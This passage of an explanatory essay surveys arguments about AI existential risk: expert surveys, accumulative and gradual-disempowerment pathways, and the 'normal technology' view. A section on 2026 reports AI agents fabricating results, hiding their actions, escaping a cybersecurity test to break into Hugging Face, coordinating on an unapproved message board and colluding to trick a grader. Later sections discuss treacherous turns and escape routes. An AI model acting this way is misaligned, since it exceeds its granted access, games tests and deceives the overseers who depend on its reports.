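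The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the mugging objection does not apply. Price also argues that ordinary safety practice requires action even at low probabilities when the possible damage is great. NASA managers aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle Challenger, which carried seven people. NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100, and in 1986 the shuttle exploded after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species.

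The aviation comparison is loose because airlines run that risk tens of millions of times a year and learn from each crash, whereas humanity could go extinct only once. Price's answer to the mugging also depends on the kind of estimate that AlgorithmWatch distrusts. Price accepts that such estimates are imprecise, but notes that risk managers often have nothing better than rough expert opinion and must still choose, since doing nothing is also a choice.

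That seems like a good reason to investigate the danger and take precautions. It doesn't settle how much to give up for them, because delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

In a study led by the research group MIT FutureTech, 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe over five years above 10% for 18 of 24 AI risks. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance as "intolerable" and would normally require measures to reduce it. However, the experts counted as catastrophic anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). One could agree with them that AI needs much stronger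 safeguards and still think extinction very unlikely.

### How likely experts think it is

Estimates of extinction risk depend heavily on who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with the AI researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. The table also includes results from AI Impacts' latest survey and an earlier forecasting tournament.

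| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (1,489 answers) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | The same | Median 5%, mean 16% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Participants in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament | Extinction from AI this century | About 3% | IDM |
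| Audience at Harvard, before the event | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median about 50%, mean 50.5% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |

The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about the risk, so its answers are weak evidence of wider opinion. AI Impacts surveyed a broader group, inviting researchers at 19,874 email addresses who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% responded. Staff of the frontier AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

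The AI Impacts question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and sets no deadline, so a 10% answer to it is a milder claim than Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for the death of all humans within a decade. Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that Hinton called "not an unreasonable estimate". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 question. Wording does affect the answers in these surveys. When AI Impacts asked when every task would be automated, the date for even odds was 2042, but when it asked about every occupation, the date was 2098.

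Some people who have worked at AI laboratories give much higher figures. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

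In AI Impacts' latest survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. But modest disagreements about each step of an argument multiply into large ones about its conclusion. Suppose a researcher gives each of the five steps a 40% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1%. With 63% for each step the result is about 10%, and with 76% it is about 25%. (Few people reason so evenly, and this leaves out any route to catastrophe that bypasses the five steps.)

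In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such differences and surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Their answers clustered around two views. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn off a system that behaved badly. Those who saw future AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect it to develop a drive for self-preservation.

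Only 21% of the sample knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The survey also asked about "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term well or fairly well, 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than rejection of it. The evidence for this is thin. The correlations between familiarity and concern are weak, and they could arise because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Participants' views also barely changed after they read short texts that included warnings about advanced AI. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, their views would probably have changed more, though they read for only a few minutes. The two camps did agree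 on some points, since 77% of the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions. Some fabricated results, and some tried to hide what they had done, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two months later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated over several days on an unapproved message board.

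Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents worked together to cheat on a test that included some impossible problems. They tried to trick the automated system that graded them, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

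A less alarming explanation is that the agents were too persistent and had no goal of their own. Parts of their task could not be done honestly, and they kept going where a person would have given up or asked for help. SMARTmania reports that the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack did so mainly to find out how the test's grading worked and get around it. If this explanation is right, clearer limits and better training might correct the fault, and the incident was far from a plan to displace humanity.

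Over-persistence is probably the better description of what happened, but that does not refute the argument about control. Instrumental convergence predicts that a system will seek access and resources nobody offered it even when its goal was assigned, as these agents did. Even the self-sacrifice fits, because survival matters to such a system only as a means to its goal, and here the group could continue without the individual.

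The incident gives much less support to the idea of a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well to hide a long-term goal until it is stronger. The agents knew they were in a test, but they responded by attacking the grading, not by feigning good behavior. This is still a problem for anyone who relies on test scores.

Outsiders also have an incomplete record. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to one week of a two-month episode, according to *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* in The Indian Express. The investigators needed AI to sift the material, and METR's chief scientist called its analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, which would help establish why the agents acted as they did.

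### What people who fear loss of control ask for

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy, and people who share this fear now disagree about what to do. Yoshua Bengio, who signed it, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that deploying dangerous models that could evade human control was "not acceptable".

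Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will kill everyone, because the AI will end up pursuing goals other than those its developers specified in training. In 2023 Yudkowsky called for limits on computing power, backed by air strikes on data centres if necessary.

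Amodei wants to slow AI development but not stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that a swarm he feared could take over the internet might be only 6 to 12 months away. He proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, the companies would use the extra time for work such as alignment, testing and interpretability (studying what happens inside a model). Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers.

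In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, audits and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people. He argues that careful developers and governments can make the risk of disaster very small, and rejects the idea that its probability is fixed. He opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

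In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that good practice and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz adds that by racing to set an example on safety, Anthropic also draws its rivals into the race towards superintelligence. Irving also considers Amodei's plan too weak, and says companies could stop without waiting for their competitors to agree.

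## The case that present harms can add up to an existential threat

The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that a biased hiring program and the end of humanity can be stages of the same problem. People who put present harms first and people who fear loss of control mostly treat them as separate problems.

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive pathway, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence with the wrong goals, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative pathway, many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this with climate change, in which individually minor greenhouse gas emissions can together change the climate irreversibly. If she is right, people who work on bias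 and misinformation may already be reducing existential risk, even if they don't believe in it.

### How small failures could become large ones

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to describe four stages. The first is an initial disturbance, such as a trading error at one bank. The disturbance spreads because other firms' programs react to the prices it moved. Feedback amplifies it when falling prices trigger automatic sales that push prices lower still. At some threshold, the market suddenly stops working.

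A superintelligence on the decisive pathway would disrupt almost everything by itself, whereas on the accumulative pathway many AI systems each disrupt only part of society, and the disruptions become dangerous by overlapping. For instance, a government's use of AI surveillance provokes resistance, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions grow weaker. Those institutions are then less able to handle an economic crisis that other AI systems have caused. Kasirzadeh's argument depends most on the claim that each disruption leaves society less able to correct the next.

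### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Her main illustration is a thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER", in which several harms have built up by 2040, before a shock hits. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use networks of household devices to attack national infrastructure. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have gone, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Bias plays a smaller part, through AI systems that single people out for unjustified scrutiny.

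| Step | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up | All the MISTER harms grow worse together | Governments, companies and voters contain none of them in time |
| Trigger | An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once | The grids share weaknesses, or the attackers find many separate ones |
| Blackout | Billions of people lose power and essential services | Engineers cannot restore power quickly, and backups run out |
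| Crash | Financial markets collapse | Authorities cannot halt trading or rescue banks |
| Unrest | Riots spread, and old disinformation makes it harder to restore order | Beliefs formed before the blackout stop people from cooperating after it |
| War | Regional conflicts grow into larger wars | Governments in crisis choose to fight |
| Permanent collapse | Civilisation does not recover | No surviving region can rebuild |

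Kasirzadeh gives no probability for this scenario. If each of the seven steps had an even chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have less than a 1% chance of happening. But society could also collapse in many other ways, so the accumulative pathway must be more likely than this one scenario. Some steps have partial precedents, though the permanent collapse has none. In 2003, for example, cascading failures blacked out large parts of North America and Europe, but engineers restored power within days.

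### AI as a factor that worsens other risks

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest claim that AI could make another catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with, even if it does not destroy humanity's prospects itself. Ord calls anything with this effect an existential risk factor. War between great powers is the usual example, because it might lead governments to use nuclear or biological weapons.

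They were writing before ChatGPT appeared, about AI that already existed or was expected soon, so their argument does not depend on superintelligence. An AI arms race could raise tension between nuclear powers and make a first strike more likely. AI systems promote misinformation on social media because it holds people's attention. That misinformation could keep people from getting vaccinated in a pandemic worse than COVID-19, or delay action on climate change. AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power permanently. Cyberattacks matter in this account only because they raise tension between states, and none of the pathways starts with biased decisions.

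Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think rivalry between states is especially important to study because it bears on five of their six sources of existential risk. They call such comparisons "speculative at best", since they counted connections without estimating their strength. Their analysis gives reasons to think that AI could affect the risk of nuclear war, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

### Losing influence without a collapse

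*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without anything breaking down. People influence institutions partly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Companies also serve people because they need workers and customers, and governments because they need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions stop needing people and have less reason to serve them.

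Kulveit and colleagues compare the result with rentier states, which are funded by income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens, and so have less reason to listen to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies could be in the same position. If it also automated its police and army, it would no longer depend on officers who might refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the government shared out the profits from AI as a remedy, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They also expect losses of influence in one area to cause losses in others, since companies that have replaced their workers can use their profits to lobby against laws protecting human jobs. Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system seeks power, because companies and governments that keep people in charge fall behind those that don't. In the milder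 version, people may grow richer while losing influence, but in the worst, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and other necessities.

The blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario would play a different role in each of the three mechanisms. For Kasirzadeh, it is the final shock to a society that AI has already weakened. For Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, the main danger would be that a government blamed a rival and started a nuclear war. The catastrophe Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require a blackout, and a long one might even give people back some of their influence, because institutions would need them again.

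*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment under "gradual loss of control". Both are slow, but they call for different evidence. Failing institutions would support Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk, whereas Kulveit and colleagues, who describe gradual disempowerment, expect institutions that may work very well without serving people.

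### Whether repeated shocks weaken a society or teach it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People who lose work or freedom tend to organise. Jedlička's examples range from the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, to the Writers Guild of America, which demanded protection from AI in 2023. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so AI is unlikely to affect them all in the same way.

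The objection is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative pathway includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, although they think AI policing could predict and suppress it. But Kasirzadeh's conclusion depends on her assumption that damage outpaces recovery.

As an invented example, suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 10 in each shock and regains 6 before the next. Its resilience falls below 40 at the 14th shock. If the society also learns, so that each shock does 10% less damage than the one before, its resilience never falls below 83 and starts to recover after the fifth shock. The outcome depends on the rates of damage, repair and learning, and nobody has measured these for AI.

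The speed of AI progress is a reason to side with Kasirzadeh, because a society that needs years to learn from a shock cannot do so if the next one arrives within months. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias, because societies have often corrected their mistakes with technology but might not be able to correct a technology more intelligent than people. Resistance can also do damage by turning into violent conflict or giving a government an excuse to entrench itself.

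### Whether the loss would be permanent

Many civilisations have collapsed, and humanity has outlived all of them. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread across the world, but not that the damage would be permanent, since economies recovered. The MISTER scenario is therefore a better argument for catastrophic harm than for an existential threat. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her view, which she calls "accumulative AI catastrophic risk".

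In most of the pathways Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe, a nuclear winter or an engineered disease would cause the permanent damage, so their argument does not require AI itself to cause it. Whether such catastrophes could end humanity's prospects is a separate dispute.

Kulveit and colleagues have the best argument that disempowerment would be permanent, because the strikes, elections and revolts people would use to regain their influence would stop working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Handing decisions to machines does not meet this test as long as people can still change the rules or take the decisions back. Disempowerment in one country would not meet it either if people elsewhere kept control. Kulveit and colleagues worry,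 however, that countries which limited AI would fall behind economically, and that the states where people had the least influence would become the most powerful.

### Whether anyone could see a threshold coming

Kasirzadeh lists thresholds and early warning signals among the open questions and proposes monitoring and computer simulations to study them. Kulveit and colleagues, who also don't know where the tipping points lie, suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of laws.

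Familiar statistics could mislead. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete, so a government watching wages would feel reassured until late in the process. Data from chatbot conversations can show what happens to individual users, but not how close an economy or a state is to a tipping point. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines patterns of disempowerment in real conversations, but describes the kind that Kulveit and colleagues discuss as more permanent and structural.

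The accumulative view is as hard to refute as the idea of a treacherous turn because its threshold is unknown, but researchers could test part of it. If AI is making societies less resilient, they should take longer to recover from similar outages, frauds and scandals as AI use spreads. Faster recovery would suggest they are learning.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) look for evidence in the history of social media. They argue that safety testing neglects harms that build up over time, because testers usually check one output at a time. For example, a chatbot might give a user a series of replies that are each acceptable but together make it harder for the user to trust other people.

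The evidence cited for this case includes research on social media which found that approval for expressing moral outrage made people express more of it later. Another study found that social media use was associated with higher well-being in some teenagers and lower well-being in others. Three weeks of repeated contact with a flattering chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social contact. But a four-week trial found no significant effect from the kinds of chatbot use that researchers assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, which could mean the chatbot harmed them or that people who were already struggling used it more.

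Li and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots may not affect people the way social media does, and that no study has established a complete loop in which flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy reinforce one another. They do not claim that accumulative harms are as severe as existential threats. Their evidence on AI covers individuals over a few weeks, so it supports the idea that small effects can build up in a person, but it does not show that such effects could bring down a society.

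### What the view implies for AI ethics and AI safety

If present harms can accumulate into an existential threat, AI ethics researchers, who mostly study harms such as discrimination, need to work with AI safety researchers, who mostly study dangerous capabilities and technical failures. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers from the two fields, collected up to July 2025. They classed 95.4% as disengaged from the other field. Of the rest, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side without discussing their disagreements, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 rejected the other field's approach outright. Only 1.48% of ethics papers rejected the other field's approach outright, but this was more than four times the rate among safety papers.

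A paper on face recognition may have no reason to discuss superintelligence, so the large figure for disengagement does not measure hostility. The classification is also uncertain, because an AI model scored the papers and agreed only modestly with the researchers until they revised some of their own scores after reading its reasons.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields worry about opaque models, unreliable tests and weak governance. They suggest studying how safeguards interfere with one another, since some methods of reducing toxic language have made models' predictions more biased against marginalised groups. Researchers can cooperate on such problems without accepting the accumulative view, because unreliable tests are a problem whether one fears discrimination or an AI takeover.

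AI systems that are safe individually may be dangerous together, for instance because they share a fault or fail to coordinate. This possibility is particularly important to the accumulative view, but only six of the 163 papers that were not disengaged dealt with it.

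## The case that AI is a normal technology and resilience is the answer

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect people to have time to recover from the kinds of disruption Kasirzadeh describes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. Like Kasirzadeh, they worry about gradual harms such as entrenched bias, lost trust and growing inequality. They think these harms matter far more than a sudden takeover but are unlikely to be existential.

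### Why a new capability may change little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between invention, application and adoption. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Application turns the method into a product, and adoption happens when people and organisations change how they work to use it. They argue that most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in society.

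Electricity is the main precedent cited for the view that AI is a normal technology. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity had little effect on measured productivity. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. The American software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to move slowly.

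Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control. They accept that AI may become more capable indefinitely, but distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. They would use restricted access, monitoring and automatic shut-offs to keep capable systems from gaining dangerous power, whereas people who fear a takeover mostly try to give powerful systems the right goals. They also expect companies to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owner would switch it off well before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

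This reasoning is weakest against a system that behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem and note that developers already test for it. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 gained access that nobody had given them, so a system can sometimes acquire some power before people adopt it.

### Stopping attacks where they land

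A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user intends marketing or phishing. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that training models to refuse harmful requests will either block many honest users or fail to stop determined criminals. They would put the main defences where the attack arrives, using email filters, browsers that block fraudulent websites, and staff who can recognise phishing. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict dangerous materials.

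These are examples of resilience. The alternative they criticise is nonproliferation, which means limiting who may have powerful models, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. They have two main objections. The limits would be hard to enforce, because many organisations already know how to build capable models and the cost keeps falling, and they would leave society dependent on a few companies and models. If thousands of products ran on the same model, one flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Windows. And if someone stole the restricted model, everyone who had relied on the restriction would be unprepared.

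The journalist Derek Thompson questioned whether AI is normal in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He accepted the argument about jobs but thought AI's dangers were unusual enough to justify extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so slow adoption offers no protection against misuse. Their case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on how much governments invest in defence.

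Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can track enriched uranium, which is hard to make, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most, so they think nonproliferation can delay the spread of AI capabilities by only that long. To delay it further, governments would have to control which models and research anyone may publish. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of these controls, and online banking came to rely on encryption.

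A few months may matter more than this suggests, since a company can repair a flaw in that time if it knows about it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree that time helps, saying evaluations before a model's release could give defenders a head start. They also admit that resilience has a poor record. It needs legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and small businesses to act together, while a president acting alone can restrict a handful of AI companies. If governments continue to neglect resilience, the choice may be between nonproliferation and very little protection.

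The two strategies can also conflict. Making powerful AI widely available helps defenders, but it would make a superintelligence harder to contain if one appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to reverse course. They argue that other measures, including early warning systems, incident reports and whistleblower protection, would help whichever view of AI is right. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, adds that their argument does not count against laws on harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

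### Checkpoints on the way to a catastrophe

Four AI researchers had already argued in 2023 that people would get many chances to stop a dangerous AI. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues begin by explaining that one species drives another extinct by competing for the same resources, hunting it, or altering its environment. They say that AI cannot currently do any of these to us.

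AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence that understood its position would want to keep us alive. It could do without us only if machines ran the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories. Automating all of these would take a long time, and people could stop at each major step. They could also refuse to give AI control of nuclear or biological weapons. A superintelligence might trick people into helping it, and Richards and colleagues think the best way to prepare for that is to fight the AI-assisted scams that already exist.

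Swoboda and colleagues reply that most of these checkpoints come too late. A superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the earliest checkpoint, the decision whether to build a superintelligence, more promising. But developers would have to recognise the danger beforehand, and new abilities have often surprised them. Competitors would also have to agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023.

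The reply about late checkpoints persuades only someone who thinks such a system is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it is, because any AI would face people with AI tools of their own. The checkpoints argument has another weakness that does not depend on superintelligence, which is that people may not use their opportunities to intervene. If they had an independent 50% chance of missing each of five checkpoints, they would have only about a 3% chance of missing all five. But commercial rivalry could make them miss every one for the same reason, and then five checkpoints would offer little more safety than one.

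Companies can slow down, at least briefly. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks. Anthropic did this alone, so the delay doesn't show that competitors would stop together.

### What 2026 did to the theory

The wider economy behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. In May 2026 they and Thompson agreed that growth was average, that US unemployment was below 5%, and that employment was rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor had also warned in their 2025 essay against judging adoption by the number of users. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

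Software teams have adopted AI much faster than the history of electricity would suggest. According to a post by Narayanan, by September 2026 many companies and teams had AI writing nearly all their code, which people had only hoped for or feared a year earlier. Narayanan responds that companies still need engineers, that they release software only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users is unclear. This is a fair defence of the claim that effects lag behind use. It is a weaker defence of the claim that organisations take decades to change, although software may be an exception because its teams can reverse mistakes more easily than hospitals can.

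AI's results in mathematics challenge the theory in a different way. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, using an average of three hours of computing per problem, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #189*. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge then proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected AI to do best where success is easy to check, and a computer can check a proof. But they had also predicted that AI would far surpass people in relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, and mathematical research is a large addition to those.

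They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting. That prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems. In spring 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points per question.

Agents now finish software tasks that would take a person many hours, though the exact number is uncertain. METR estimates how long a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR's estimate for this model was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but that METR considered none of its figures reliable.

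Results from ordinary work are lower, as the theory predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam calculates that benchmark-based forecasts of the task length AI can complete 80% of the time are too high by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Even so, agents' success rate on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

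### Whether AI can do AI research

AI research matters more to this dispute than any other kind of work, because AI that improved itself might advance faster than slow adoption would otherwise allow. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could automate this research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

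Narayanan and Kapoor, working with a larger team, had reached a similar result in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026). They gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the answers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents had six days each and scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents could read the literature and run hundreds of experiments, but they gave up their most ambitious ideas within a day and stuck with poor ones. The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written the answers and might have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they are known for one side of this debate.

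Even so, AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times and says METR thought AI's own work probably caused most of the acceleration. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports the objections that Anthropic removed too much data from the public version for outsiders to check it properly, and that the company's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities.

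Narayanan and Kapoor expect the parts of research that AI cannot do to limit how fast research can go. If AI did half the work a hundred times faster and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only about twice as fast. But if AI did 90% of the work at that speed, research would go about nine times as fast, so the limit weakens quickly as AI takes over more of the work. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic withheld its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

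In the September post, Narayanan calls the human bottleneck "a good thing" because it gives people places to oversee the process. Narayanan writes that this balance could break if AI improved itself in a closed loop without people, and that regulators should target that loop. This is a significant change of emphasis from the 2025 essay, which said the speed of progress in methods was not directly relevant to AI's effects and mostly favoured regulating how people use AI over how companies develop it. Narayanan still doubts that a closed loop would produce superintelligence, but now agrees with Amodei that this part of development needs rules.

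### What would count against the view

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor raise the worry that their worldview is "almost tautological". They also warn readers against adopting it just because one new model disappoints, and by the same logic one impressive model should not refute it. Even many months of surprising results would not necessarily refute a theory about decades, so its defenders need to say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

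A closed loop that kept accelerating would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. So would companies handing dangerous systems, such as power grids, to AI without first testing it on less important work. The most telling evidence against resilience would be damage that spread faster than any local defence could contain it. A successful attack on a poorly protected school would not count, because they expect such attacks. Resilience would have failed if well-funded banks, hospitals and power companies had the same AI as the attackers, used it competently and still could not repair their systems in time.

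This possibility came closer in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They kept their methods secret and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes how the two companies, six other technology firms and the US government urged everyone to switch quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Switching is a form of resilience because it protects people no matter who finds the weaknesses next. But defenders have time to switch partly because the two companies had more capable models than everyone else and didn't reveal their methods. Nonproliferation tries to preserve this kind of advantage. If open-weight models catch up within months, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, organisations that have not switched by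 then could be exposed.

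## Misinformation: how AI produces it and what damage has been measured

False beliefs have no fix equivalent to replacing weak cryptography before anyone exploits it. How well a society copes with AI misinformation depends on how many people encounter it and how much it changes what they think and do.

AI produces false content in three main ways. Chatbots make mistakes, propagandists use AI to deceive, and people use it to imitate real individuals as part of a campaign, out of malice or for attention.

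### Errors that nobody asked for

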